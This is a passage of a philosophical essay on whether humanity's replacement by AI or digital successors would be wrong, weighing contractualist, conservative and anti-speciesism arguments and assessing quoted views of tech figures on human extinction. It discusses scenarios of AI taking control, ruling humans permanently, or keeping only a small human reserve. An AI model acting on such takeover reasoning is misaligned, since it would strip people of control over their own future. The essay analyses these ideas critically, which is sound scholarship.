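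Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch, who sees a 50% chance that humanity will gradually give up control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with the last people most likely dying between 2040 and 2050. This is one researcher's judgment, and its least certain part is the step from losing control to dying out, since a civilisation that could feed everyone with a tiny share of its resources might do so.

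But that protection would have to continue. Suppose each century brings a 1% chance (an invented number) that whoever is in charge stops protecting humans, and that humans can't recover from this. Humans would then have about a 37% chance of lasting 10,000 years (0.99¹⁰⁰) and a 0.004% chance of lasting 100,000 (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰). Both periods are far longer than Torres's "brief moment," but coexistence could still end in replacement.

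Some people building AI seem to expect humanity to lose power rather than die out. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a conversation with a developer at a large AI lab who expected a superintelligence, which he hoped would be benevolent, to rule over humanity permanently. He said this was "not my preferred outcome" but much better than his greatest fear, that everyone might die.

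Teslo found that this way of thinking was not unusual in the city, where people call it "handover" and many count it among the better outcomes. Teslo also overheard people say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them, but thinks this is a minority view and that most people want humanity to survive. We can't judge how common either attitude is from one writer's impressions of mostly unnamed people, but those impressions do show that someone can expect humans to lose control, help build the technology responsible, and still dread extinction.

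Teslo objects when people describe handover as a success. Humans would be "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation they no longer directed, and Teslo can't see what democracy would mean there or when most of humanity would have agreed to this arrangement. Ana's sister might live well in such a world, but she couldn't stop the AI if it later decided it had a better use for her land.

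## Reasons to care whether Homo sapiens survives

Ana's sister would have a complaint if an AI took her land, and so would anyone a machine killed, sterilised or uploaded by force. These are wrongs to particular people, and someone neutral about extinction can condemn them. A reason to care about *Homo sapiens* itself has to explain why it would still be a loss if worthy successors replaced humans and nobody had anything to complain about. That makes it what Torres calls a further-loss view, but one in which successors can't simply make up for the loss.

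### What people could refuse

In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, bring pain or death to people who already exist, and traumatise them. Finneron-Burns applies Scanlon's test of whether anybody could reasonably reject the principle behind an act, and concludes that only the pain, the deaths and the trauma count.

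Under contractualism, an objection to a principle must come from an individual and concern what the principle does to that individual. A child who is never conceived has no standpoint from which to object. The end of civilisation may be a great loss, but a person can object to it only to the extent that it affects their own life.

Replacement without consent fails this test even if nobody dies early. Suppose a company secretly releases a virus that makes everyone infertile but does no other harm, then offers each household a digital child. People who wanted biological children could reject any principle that allowed this. People who didn't want them could reject it too, because they would grow old in a dying species, knowing that somebody else had chosen this for them.

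Contractualism permits replacement if everyone freely accepts it, because then nobody has an objection. This condition is demanding, because contractualists don't let small gains to many people add up to outweigh a serious harm to one. If even a small minority refused to give up having biological children, the majority couldn't simply outvote them. But the minority couldn't forbid everyone else to have digital children, since that would burden many people and the minority could still have children of their own. They could reasonably insist on the means to do so, such as land, doctors and a say in the laws. So contractualism supports keeping humans around for as long as some people want to be human.

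Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to the assumption that merely possible people have no claims. If they are right, the children who would never be born have a complaint, which strengthens the case against an empty world. But this gives little support for preserving *Homo sapiens* in particular, because possible digital people would have claims too, and there could be vastly more of them.

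### Needing somebody to come after us

The trauma of being the last generation could include a loss of purpose as well as grief. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine living to a normal age but knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days after our death. He expects that many of our projects, such as looking for a cure for cancer, would seem pointless. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, he concludes that, in one specific sense, our own survival matters less to us than the survival of the human race. We find things worth doing even though we know we will die, but the imminent end of humanity would make it much harder for anything to matter to us.

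The philosopher Toby Handfield also thinks the main reasons to delay extinction come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to favour ending the species eventually, so our descendants may face a tragic choice between the two kinds of reasons.

Scheffler's scenario has no successors in it, so it doesn't show whether the people who come after us need to be human. That seems to depend on the project. A mathematician could happily leave an unfinished proof to a digital successor. An oncologist might be less happy, because uploads would have no use for cancer research, but could still be glad that the disease was gone. A poet who writes about hunger and childbirth may need readers with bodies. The successors' attitudes would also matter, because heirs who had grown up with us and loved the poems would be much more reassuring than strangers.

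Scheffler has a separate argument about what valuing involves. It would be odd to say that you value a friendship or a forest but don't care at all whether it lasts. So people who value humanity already have a reason to sustain it. But this reason is only as good as the attitude behind it. People have valued empires and aristocracies, which doesn't show that anyone should have preserved them. The argument also doesn't apply to someone who values friendship and science but not the species.

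Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, gives a more psychological account. We become attached to parts of our lives, and breaking those attachments is painful, so we have a reason to favour things people are attached to over things nobody is attached to. This reason weakens as attachments shift. If people came to love digital grandchildren as much as biological ones over ten generations, it would give them little reason to preserve biological humans. Scheffler's and Quigley's accounts therefore count heavily against a sudden replacement but permit a slow one, provided people's attachments shift along with it.

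### Keeping what is already here

Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable even when we could replace it with something of greater value. We can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or because of our special relation to it, and not just for the amount of value in it. A town might refuse to replace its medieval bridge with an architect's new design, while recognizing that the new bridge would be more beautiful. Cohen also suggests, more briefly, that we should accept some things as given instead of trying to shape everything.

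Shiller's opponents need an argument like Cohen's, because Shiller's proposal doesn't replace any person who already exists. On Cohen's view, we have a reason to keep the existing species, along with its languages and families, even if what came next would be better.

The bias is not absolute, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* points out, so it matters how much better the replacement would be. In the earlier worked example, the average view favoured replacement by 6 to 5 and the total view by 120 to 1. If we counted existing things double, an arbitrary figure, we would keep the humans on the average view but still choose the digital minds on the total view.

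The size of the budget may matter too, since keeping the humans took only about 0.1% of a much larger one. A rich town can reasonably spend more on its old bridge than a poor one. If the same is true of a rich civilisation, Cohen's argument supports keeping some humans much more strongly than it supports having no successors.

One objection is that this kind of conservatism protects whatever happened to arrive first. If digital minds had been here before us, it would have protected them from being replaced by humans. Once successors had taken over, it would give them a reason not to make way for us again. A conservative can accept this, since the point is to cherish what actually exists. But then the argument favors humanity only because we are already here, and doesn't show that there is anything special about us.

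Nebel, in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, raises problems for both Cohen's and Scheffler's versions of conservatism and proposes one based on concern for the good of the thing we might destroy. This works well for people, because dying would make them worse off no matter who replaced them. It is harder to see how a species could be worse off, apart from its members. If it can't, Nebel's version strongly protects everyone alive but doesn't protect *Homo sapiens* as a species.

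### Valuing humanity for its own sake

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2020) compares two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is to maximise the number of happy lives. The other, which he defends, is that humanity has "final value," meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not just because it is useful. We can value something this way without wanting more of it. Finneron-Burns gives the example of the Great Sphinx of Giza, which people want to preserve but don't want a second one of. So Frick can want humanity to survive without having to prefer a trillion digital minds to 10 billion humans.

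Finneron-Burns objects that humans, unlike the Sphinx, die. If final value belongs to individual humans, we could respect it without creating any more of them, and the species would end. Frick has told Finneron-Burns that he doesn't intend this. If final value belongs to humanity as a whole, humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees keep growing. Frick seems to need this second reading. Someone can plant trees to keep a forest alive without wanting more forests, although it isn't clear how many trees are enough.

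A bigger problem is that the features Frick finds special in humanity aren't obviously tied to the species. Worthy successors could have everything on his list, which includes complex language, rational thought, sensitivity to moral reasons, art, music, science and a sense of history. He could reply that a perfect copy of a painting isn't the painting, but that would repeat Cohen's reason.

One of Frick's own examples even counts in favour of some successors. He imagines a series of human generations that each start from scratch, unaware that earlier ones existed. He thinks this would lose much of what we mean by "humanity." Digital heirs who knew our history and carried on our arguments would preserve more of it than those humans would. Frick also wants humanity to flourish, not just survive. His account gives us a strong reason to avoid a break in human culture, but a much weaker one to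 oppose a slow handover to beings who continue it.

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who wrote about the ethics of technology, ties value more closely to humans. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argues that humans can take responsibility for other beings, and that this ability gives us a duty to ensure that beings who have it continue to exist. His model is a parent with a newborn, who must act because the child can't. He wants the effects of our actions to be compatible with the permanence of "genuine human life," and thinks that nobody may gamble with the existence or essence of humanity.

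An AI might be responsible too, in which case the duty to keep responsible beings in the world would not require humans. Jonas would need another argument to get from responsibility to genuine human life, since an upload could presumably look after a child. His ban on gambling gives a better reason to oppose replacement. A machine that talks fluently about duty may have no more moral understanding than a recording, and the ban would forbid us to find out by handing over the world. But the ban is extremely strict, and would rule out the 90/10 gamble that Christiano uses as a benchmark. Jonas's full view allows no replacement, however slow, though his argument from responsibility alone would allow replacement by truly responsible successors.

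### The charge of speciesism

All these reasons give some weight to being human, and critics call that speciesism. Peter Singer, who took the word from Richard Ryder, described it in 1975 as "a prejudice or attitude of bias," as *Science and Speciesism* recounts. The argument behind the charge runs roughly as follows:

1. It is wrong to count someone's interests for less because of their race, since race makes no difference in itself to how much those interests matter.
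2. Species makes no such difference in itself either.
3. So it is wrong to count a being's interests for less because of its species.

If a human and a digital person have equally strong interests, anyone who puts the human first just for being human is making the same kind of mistake as a racist. Larry Page accused Elon Musk of speciesism for objecting to a takeover by digital minds. The charge is harder to answer about digital minds than about animals, because people who put humans before pigs can point to our languages, sciences and moral codes, which worthy successors would also have.

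Williams (2006), in *The Human Prejudice*, answers that humans matter more *to us*, and that we can favour them without believing they matter more in the scheme of things. There is no cosmic point of view from which anyone could correct us. When we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without asking how rational or self-aware they are. If critics say self-awareness is what really counts, Williams asks why. We value self-awareness, but we also value being human, and neither value has support from outside the human point of view.

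Williams also rejects the comparison with racism. When racists and sexists had to justify themselves, they seldom thought it enough to say that someone was black or a woman, so they made false claims about intelligence or character, which helped to keep the discrimination going. "It's a human being" seems to work as a reason without such support. Williams concedes that it could still be a prejudice, since a critic could say that a prejudice nobody tries to justify is especially deep.

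His other contrast is that animals can't argue with us, so the only question about them is how we should treat them. A white man who thought this was the only question about black people would already be prejudiced. Williams's defence is weakest in the case that concerns AI futurists, because successors could argue with us. He accepts that this would matter, and says that anyone who took the same attitude to intelligent visitors from space would have "seriously underestimated the problem."

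Williams then imagines that the visitors are benevolent, fair-minded and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They conclude that things will never go well in our part of the universe until we are gone. He suspects that people who reject species loyalty couldn't justify resisting, and asks them, "Which side are you on?" In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) quotes Singer's answer, "I'm on the side that does what is right." Singer thinks it far-fetched that a fair judge could ever reach such a verdict, but would accept our removal if it were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. Savulescu says we could still resist out of self-interest. Grau objects that the question was whether resistance could be morally justified.

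Contractualism gives a better answer. Anyone could reasonably reject a principle that allowed others to kill them for the good of the galaxy, and fair-minded aliens should be able to understand why. Humans therefore don't need species loyalty to justify resisting. Loyalty makes a difference only if the aliens ask us to die out voluntarily and most people are inclined to agree. Someone who identified with humanity would then have a reason to argue against dying out, even though a contractualist would have no objection.

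Savulescu also calls species membership arbitrary, because it depends on who can interbreed or on chromosome structure. He imagines finding out that half the people we know are made of silicon instead of carbon. Grau agrees that we probably wouldn't be much bothered, but says this shows only that the biologist's idea of a species isn't the one we care about. He thinks the idea that matters morally is our everyday one of our own kind, which is much older than genetics and would include the silicon people.

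This is a good reply, but it weakens the case against replacement. If silicon neighbours can count as our own kind, digital people who grow up among us might come to count as well. Loyalty would then be a reason not to hand the world to strangers, but not necessarily a reason to oppose a slow change in who "we" are. Finneron-Burns uses Williams to support a stricter view, that our kinship with our own species is a reason to define humanity as including human bodies. That view rules out replacement by machines entirely, but it depends on our not coming to feel the same kinship with machines, and people already get quite attached to much less advanced ones.

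### Family, species and race

People who defend species loyalty often compare it to love for one's family, as Nina Panickssery does in her 2025 essay *Why I am not a successionist*. She concedes that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify, and says she opposes human replacement because she prefers her own kind. She also prefers her relatives to strangers with similar traits, and would not have her relatives killed or sterilised to make way for smarter, kinder and happier people.

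Killing or sterilising her relatives would wrong them even if she couldn't stand them, so the example doesn't test partiality on its own. A better example is a couple who could either have a biological child or raise a digital child who would be somewhat happier. Most of us think it would be permissible for them to have the biological child, and hardly anyone would call them bigots for it.

This permission may not extend from families to species. Family partiality seems acceptable partly because it rests on relationships built over years of looking after one another, whereas race is only a shared trait. Species looks more like race by this standard, because you have never met most of the eight billion humans alive and might know a digital colleague far better. Racists have also described their race as an extended family, so comparing humanity to a family can't be enough by itself to justify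 favoring humans.

Whether partiality to our species is prejudice depends more on what people do with it. Parents may spend their savings on their own child's education, but they may not rob another child to pay for it or deny that the other child has rights. Racism did much of its harm by denying rights to people who already existed. Someone who wants humans to go on having human children takes nothing from digital people who don't exist yet. Partiality to our species therefore need not be prejudice when it is a reason not to create successors or to keep a fair share of the world for humans, but it is prejudice when people use it to excuse owning, mistreating or deleting digital people who already exist.

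Panickssery calls her preference biologically hardwired. One commenter replied that the urge to hurt people who vigorously oppose us is hardwired too, and that decent people work hard to set it aside. That seems right, so biology can't justify the preference, though it may explain it. Panickssery defends the preference better in her comments. She doesn't expect other people to prefer her family to theirs, but she does expect them to agree that everyone may prefer their own, and to share her wish for the species to exist. This makes humanity's survival a common project, and people can have good reason to protect it, as they would a public park, without claiming that nothing better could take its place.

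She accepts even large improvements if they happen very gradually, each generation endorses the next, and nobody replaces anybody at a particular moment. On her view, it would be fine for chimpanzees to evolve into humans. It would be different if chimpanzees farmed llamas for meat, and the llamas became clever and morally good, then peacefully sterilised the chimpanzees and took over the planet.

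She even thinks it might be acceptable to upload her family and simulate their evolution at enormous speed. The uploads would have to be faithful, and every generation would have to live a full life, because she values her children for themselves, not only as a step towards grandchildren. She is unsure about editing herself, one gene at a time, into her own remote descendant, but leans towards yes if she could reflect on each step. So her essay supports gradual replacement by descendants and opposes replacement by AIs built from scratch, even if the AIs would be better.

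### Value to whom

Sigal Samuel's Vox article on the New York symposium challenges the idea that a successor could simply be more valuable than humans by asking to whom it would be more valuable. On this view, value is "always value to someone," and "we're valuable to us." Samuel recalls a Jewish teaching that everyone should carry two slips of paper, one reading "I am but dust and ashes" and the other "The world was created for me," and worries that people are forgetting the second.

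"Value to someone" could mean that nothing is good unless it is good *for* someone. Supporters of the total view can agree, because the digital minds' happiness would be good for those minds. The phrase could also mean that nothing has value unless someone values it. This second reading is more of a problem for Faggella, who wants people to ask "the cosmic questions." But he values spreading consciousness, so on Samuel's account, spreading it has value to him. The successors would presumably value themselves too.

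Giving up the cosmic point of view therefore doesn't settle the dispute in humanity's favour. Lecture notes headed *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* similarly object to Williams that a person who denies that humans matter more can also be judging from a human point of view. Samuel's stronger argument is that most people are definitely not okay with humanity's replacement. If no one can appeal to a cosmic point of view to overrule them, a small group of enthusiasts needs a very good reason to go ahead without their agreement.

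Moral realists reject Samuel's starting point. They think some things are good or bad, and give us reasons to act, regardless of what we care about. In the passages Grau quotes, Savulescu says that we have a reason to relieve someone's pain because pain is bad, not because we disapprove of it. He adds that if reasons depended on what we cared about, parents who didn't care about their children would have no reason to care about them. A realist can likewise say that a billion happy digital lives would be good even if no human valued them.

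*Science and Speciesism* quotes Sidgwick's claim that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view (if I may say so) of the Universe." Sidgwick was right to qualify the phrase, because the claim doesn't require the universe to have a point of view. A realist can drop the metaphor and say only that equal happiness matters equally wherever it occurs.

Williams holds that a person has a reason to do something only if sound reasoning could lead them to it from what already motivates them. Grau points out that this is less permissive than Savulescu makes it sound, because what motivates us includes loyalties, emotional habits and long-term projects, and imagination can change all of them. Most indifferent parents could come to care about their children by thinking properly about them. Williams's view has more difficulty with a parent whom no amount of thinking could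 bring to care. Many people will still want to say that this parent has a reason to feed the child, and here the realist seems to have the stronger argument.

But realism doesn't imply that we should let ourselves be replaced. As Grau notes, if there are reasons that don't depend on what we care about, some of them could be reasons for humans to care about humanity. Many realists think friendship gives people real reasons to favour their friends. The argument from realism to replacement also needs the premise that only impartial reasons count, or that they outweigh the others. And someone who rejects realism could still welcome replacement, if all they care about is the total amount of bliss.

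Samuel doesn't want to keep humans exactly as they are. Samuel finds Pope Leo XIV's call to "remain profoundly human," quoted in Vox, insufficient as a guide to the future because "human" has never been a fixed category. Farming changed the shape of our jaws, for instance, and algorithms are now changing our attention. The argument that we are valuable to us is therefore compatible with slow changes that people choose for themselves, but not with a replacement that a few people choose for everyone else.

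### Reasons that a successor might accept

Human loyalties may mean nothing to a machine that doesn't share them. Chakrabarti (2025), updating an earlier text by James Miller and others, wrote an open letter asking future AIs to spare humanity, and tried to find reasons that don't depend on favouring humans. One is that an AI will probably know much more later, and if it has kept humans alive, it can still act on any reason it discovers for preserving them. It might be able to bring humanity back after destroying it, but that could take more resources than leaving humans alone, and the resurrected humans would be less inclined to trust it. Sparing humanity might also persuade other powerful agents, such as aliens or rival AIs, that the AI is safe to cooperate with.

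These are sensible reasons for an AI that is unsure of its values and can safely wait. They are weaker if the AI can store enough information to recreate us with few resources, and an AI with no rivals has less need for a good reputation. They also require very little of the AI. A reserve of 40,000 people would meet even the highest estimate of the minimum viable population and preserve the option of having more humans later. The AI could take the rest of the planet without giving up that option, and the people on the reserve might have no say in anything outside it.

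## The statements critics cite and what they show

Critics think many of the people building AI would be happy to see humanity disappear. In *Tech Capitalists Don’t Care About Humans. Literally*, Torres says that many tech leaders, "from Peter Thiel to Elon Musk," hold a worldview in which digital posthumans replace us, and that they see this as progress. The evidence is mostly a few quotations that are repeated from article to article, often without their context.

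### Grading the evidence

A signed argument, such as Shiller's on artificial children, is the best guide to what somebody believes, since the author chose the words and had time to correct them. Recorded speech is as reliable for the exact words, but people talking freely exaggerate, joke and try out ideas they later drop. A second-hand report depends on somebody else's memory, and on whether that person has a reason to make the speaker look bad.

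A conditional statement has the form "I would accept this if that were true" and commits the speaker only to the link between the two. An inference from a person's other beliefs is even weaker evidence of what they think, because the critic adds a premise about where those beliefs lead, and the person may reject that premise.

These kinds overlap, since a conditional can also be recorded speech. The words around a quotation also matter. For example, Sutton once asked people to imagine that AIs take over and "kill us all," and then asked, "is it so bad?" Quoted alone, this sounds like indifference to mass killing. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives a fuller quotation, in which he next asks whether it's so bad that humans aren't the final form of intelligent life, a much milder question.

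### Larry Page, as others remember him

Critics often quote Page as holding that digital life is the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Torres quotes more of the sentence, including the claim that the outcome of letting digital minds be free is "almost certain to be good." The wording comes from the physicist Max Tegmark, whose book *Life 3.0* (2017) summarises a case he heard Page make to Musk at a party. Because this is a summary, we can't tell from it whether Page himself used the word "desirable."

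Accounts of the quarrel between Page and Musk differ. In the New York Times version, which If Anyone Builds It quotes, Page said that humans would eventually merge with intelligent machines, and that many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources until the best won. Musk replied that the machines would destroy humanity. Page insisted that his utopia was worth pursuing and called Musk a "specieist." Extinction comes up in this version only as Musk's objection. In a Business Insider version, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, the quarrel took place at Musk's 44th birthday party in 2015, and Musk answered that yes, he is pro-human.

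Musk's court testimony in April 2026 is the only one of these versions in which Page accepts human extinction outright. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* (2026), Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page replied this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives."

Testifying under oath made lying riskier for Musk, but he could still have misremembered an argument from about eleven years earlier. He also had a lot at stake. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he was seeking more than $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, and he told the jury that OpenAI exists because Page called him a speciesist. *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship* notes that he had never told the story under oath before and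 that Page hasn't commented. Page had cut off contact with Musk after Musk recruited the researcher Ilya Sutskever from Google to help start OpenAI.

Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls the story "oft-told." Musk had already told it to his biographer, Walter Isaacson. Several of the retellings probably trace back to Musk, so their number adds little evidence for the story.

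Still, Tegmark and Musk agree that Page looked forward to digital life, and according to both the press accounts and Musk's testimony, Page accused Musk of prejudice in favour of humans. That is decent evidence of what Page thought in 2015. It doesn't show that he wanted humans gone, since someone can reject partiality to humans and still want all of them to live. If Musk's testimony is accurate, Page was neutral about extinction, because "fine" means that he wouldn't mind it, not that he would prefer it. Torres adds that Google owns DeepMind, which is trying to build superintelligence, but an opinion that a Google founder gave at a party isn't evidence of DeepMind's policy.

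### Peter Thiel's hesitation

The New York Times published Ross Douthat's interview with Thiel in June 2025, so Thiel's words aren't in doubt. *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity* (Heer, 2025) reproduces the exchange and the question that led up to it. Douthat said that a number of people deeply involved in AI see it as a route to a "successor species" or to a merger of mind and machine. He asked whether Thiel thought this was fantasy, hype or something to worry about. Thiel answered vaguely, and Douthat said he thought Thiel would prefer the human race to endure.

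Thiel hesitated, and Douthat remarked on how long he was taking. "There's so many questions implicit in this," Thiel said. Douthat then asked directly whether the human race should survive, and Thiel said yes. He immediately added, "But I also would like us to radically solve these problems," and talked about overcoming death.

Heer finds it "hard to escape the conclusion" that Thiel and other billionaires are sick of the human species, but Thiel's pause has another plausible explanation. Douthat had just been talking about successor species and mergers, so "the human race" could have meant *Homo sapiens* or whatever *Homo sapiens* turns into. Thiel wants people to change their whole bodies, so he had good reason to wonder which one Douthat meant. The pause also fits a man with real doubts about whether humans should survive, so it is weak evidence for either reading. His "yes" is stronger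 evidence that he wants humanity to survive, though he didn't say which humanity he meant.

Thiel's position is clearer in another part of the interview. When the conversation turned to uploading, he said, "I'd rather have my body," and that he didn't want "just a computer program that simulates me." Torres reports these remarks and on that basis distinguishes Thiel from people who want to do away with biology. As far as Torres can tell, Thiel also doesn't endorse replacing humans with autonomous AIs.

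The same article nevertheless concludes that Thiel's view is pro-extinctionist, on the grounds that he aims to replace the species with some kind of successor. That conclusion requires that a redesigned, ageless person would no longer belong to *Homo sapiens*, and that Thiel wants nobody to remain unmodified. The first claim is arguable, but nothing in these passages supports the second.

### Elon Musk's bootloader

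The bootloader metaphor began as a worry. On 3 August 2014, Musk tweeted that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*.

The October 2026 post came from a conversation about terminology. In late September, President Trump had signed an executive order renaming artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence." *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that on 4 October Musk declared "No more AI," said that "SI" was better, and agreed to rename one of his companies to match. Another user then pointed out that Musk "was calling it SI in 2014." Musk replied that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success condition for a biological bootloader, almost certainly playing on his own earlier tweet.

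The psychologist Geoffrey Miller took the reply as a confession. In a post that Torres reproduces, he wrote that Musk had torn off the mask and burned it, and that Musk thinks humanity is "nothing more than" a bootloader. Gary Marcus shared Miller's post and said Musk was ready to replace humans with machines.

But "nothing more than" is Miller's phrase. The word "just" made the 2014 tweet a worry, but it doesn't appear in the 2026 post. Describing people by one role doesn't imply that they have no other purpose.

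The joke doesn't fully explain how Musk's comments changed between 2014, when he hoped that we weren't merely the bootloader, and 2026, when he described what a bootloader's success would look like. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats the post as a recasting of the old warning, but notes that he still talks about AI's risks. On 10 October Dean Ball wrote that Musk had also recently suggested that AI models have "moral patienthood," meaning that their interests count morally. Someone could believe this and want AIs to have a share of the future without wanting them to have all of it.

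The closest thing to a clarification is Musk's court testimony, five months before the post. According to Roytburg, Musk testified that the goal of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, was AI safety through "AI-human symbiosis." He said he wanted a future like *Star Trek*, in which humans still exist, and not like *Terminator*. He also called Page's supposed indifference to human extinction insane. Either Musk changed his mind between April and October, or the post means less than Miller and Marcus think. The second seems more likely, but he was addressing a jury in April and bantering in October, so he may not have stated his views carefully either time.

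Torres puts another Musk quotation, "Fuck Earth," at the top of the same article. It comes from an Aeon essay about Musk's case for settling people on other planets, so it is weak evidence that he wants humanity to go extinct.

### Eliezer Yudkowsky's trade-off

Yudkowsky has said more about this than anyone else here, and his statements are harder to reconcile. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* quotes him telling Faggella that he would "ultimately make that trade-off" if sacrificing humanity were a certain way, and the only way, to bring about superintelligences that care about each other and have fun. He also insisted that this isn't the trade-off we face. Torres quotes the first remark in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* without the second, which leaves readers with a worse impression than the conversation supports.

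The statement has two conditions, and Yudkowsky thinks neither holds. He doesn't believe the sacrifice would be reliable, because he expects any superintelligence built soon to kill us and produce nothing of value. He also doesn't believe it's the only way, because we could wait until we know how to build better minds safely. So the statement gives him no reason to build superintelligence now and is consistent with his campaign to stop others from building it.

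It does show that he thinks enough flourishing elsewhere could outweigh killing everyone alive, and that he could rightly make that choice for them. Many people would refuse even if both conditions held, because they think nobody has the right to make that trade. Truthdig overstates his position by writing that he would "happily" make it, when his own word was "ultimately."

Yudkowsky's remarks about children are better evidence for the critics because they don't depend on such a far-fetched condition. In another conversation that Truthdig quotes, he says he has "basic moral questions" about whether people should have human children if they could have transhuman ones. He compares an unenhanced child to one whose parents deliberately gave it a severe disability. His reasoning resembles Shiller's, and if everyone acted on it, there would be no new members of *Homo sapiens*.

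But in the same passage he sees the case for letting existing people choose eternal youth without "brain upgrades." They would still be *Homo sapiens* and wouldn't die of old age, so the species might last as long as they did. He also suggests that one might "clear all the humans off the Earth" and leave it as a park. Truthdig takes this as a callous proposal to eliminate us. But earlier in the same sentence he says there may be "enough real sentiment in people" for this to happen, which sounds more like people moving out because they love the place. The happy future he describes just before this is full of "beings of light" living in computers, some of whom may be the same people after uploading. Either way, he doesn't seem to picture ordinary humans living on Earth forever.

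He also told the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he isn't concerned about "being replaced by a better organism" but is concerned that the organism won't be better. He said this on a recording and attached no elaborate condition. The remark is consistent with either extinction neutrality or a preference for replacement.

The signed statements partly support the opposite reading. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call wiping out humanity "a grotesque tragedy in its own right." They compare killing everyone who gets in the way of one's vision to the behaviour of a supervillain. They want a future in which "humans (or our descendants)" coexist with new kinds of minds. The words in parentheses would allow for a future in which only the descendants coexist with those minds, after the last humans are gone.

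Truthdig claims that the two men "don't actually care" whether our species goes extinct and that they hide this from readers. The first claim is wrong if it means they don't care whether people get killed, because they are campaigning to prevent that. But it may be right that they wouldn't mourn the species if everyone in it had chosen to become something else.

The charge that Yudkowsky and Soares hide their support for eventually building superintelligence is mostly unfair, though not baseless. They state openly on their website that humanity should build it someday, and in 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares directs, published a note calling it "tragic" never to do so. But If Anyone Builds It explains that this discussion didn't seem important for the book's core argument, so someone who read only the printed book could easily think it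 argues against ever building superintelligence.

### Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and arguing from other beliefs

Torres reports that Altman, who runs OpenAI, thinks "we" can survive the arrival of superintelligence only by merging with machines. Altman also signed up with the start-up Nectome to have his brain preserved if he dies early, in the hope that someone can upload it. Torres cites a 2018 MIT Technology Review report for this.

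Both facts are about Altman wanting to stay alive. His arrangements for his own brain after death imply nothing about what should happen to anyone else's. His remark about merging implies that people who refuse to merge presumably won't survive, but that is a forecast, and a person can predict an outcome without wanting it. Altman appears to want humans to be transformed, which is why Torres doesn't count him as an AI successionist. Neither fact shows whether he would regret the end of unmodified humans.

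Altman's forecast may fail even for people who do merge. Scott Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that people and AIs won't merge by default, because connecting a brain to a computer is much easier than making the combination useful. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, grandmasters working with chess programs could beat programs playing alone, but now the human adds nothing. If merging with superintelligence is like this, it would stop being a competitive way to survive soon after it became possible.

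The case against Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is weaker. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he writes that rapid medical progress might greatly lengthen human life and perhaps let us increase our intelligence or "radically modify human biology." He adds that uploads "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations," but warns that they carry risks. Torres quotes this and adds in parentheses that these are risks "we'll need to overcome, because transcendence is the ultimate end-goal." The quoted passage presents transcendence only as a possibility, and the claim that it is Amodei's goal comes from Torres.

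Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never publicly say that our species should die out. The case against him rests instead on Torres's claim that coexistence would end in replacement, which is far from certain. Even if the claim is true, it doesn't show that Amodei wants the outcome his hopes would lead to, just as people who supported cheap air travel in the 1950s weren't in favour of global warming.

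Readers have drawn quite different inferences about Alexander's views. In an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker in October 2026, he wrote that permanently banning smarter-than-human AI would condemn us to "permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave." Some readers concluded that he wants AIs to take power from humans in a benevolent utopia. Torres concluded that he is the same kind of pro-extinctionist as Yudkowsky. In a signed essay on the subject, Alexander wrote, "Maybe the future should be human, and maybe it shouldn't." It seems best to take him at his word and call him undecided.

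### People without names

The bluntest statements come from unnamed people. The virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier told Vox that he meets many people working in AI who think "it would be good to wipe out people" and that a future of AIs would be better. As Torres reports, Lanier added that some of them don't want a "bio baby" because having one might attach them to the biological world when they ought to be committed to the AI of the future. He said they think having human babies is "fundamentally unethical."

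If Lanier has reported them accurately, these people are AI successionists who think replacement is better, and some apparently wouldn't object to killing. But we have only his paraphrase, and he is a critic of the industry, so "wipe out" may be his wording for something they would describe more gently. The detail about babies makes the report more believable, since it is too specific to be a loose summary of transhumanism. We still don't know how many people he means by "many," or whether any of them influences what a laboratory builds.

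There were also reports in 2025 that an employee of Musk's company xAI left after defending such views online. If the reports are right, at least one person at a leading laboratory held these views openly. That is poor evidence that the company shares them, and if xAI forced the employee out because of them, it is evidence that the company does not.

### How common the views are

Torres concludes in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that pro-extinctionism is "not a fringe ideology, but closer to the mainstream" in Silicon Valley, arguing that some of the most powerful people there accept it. Torres's list of these people includes Thiel and Altman, but neither has clearly said that humans should disappear. The list is much shorter if it includes only people who have.

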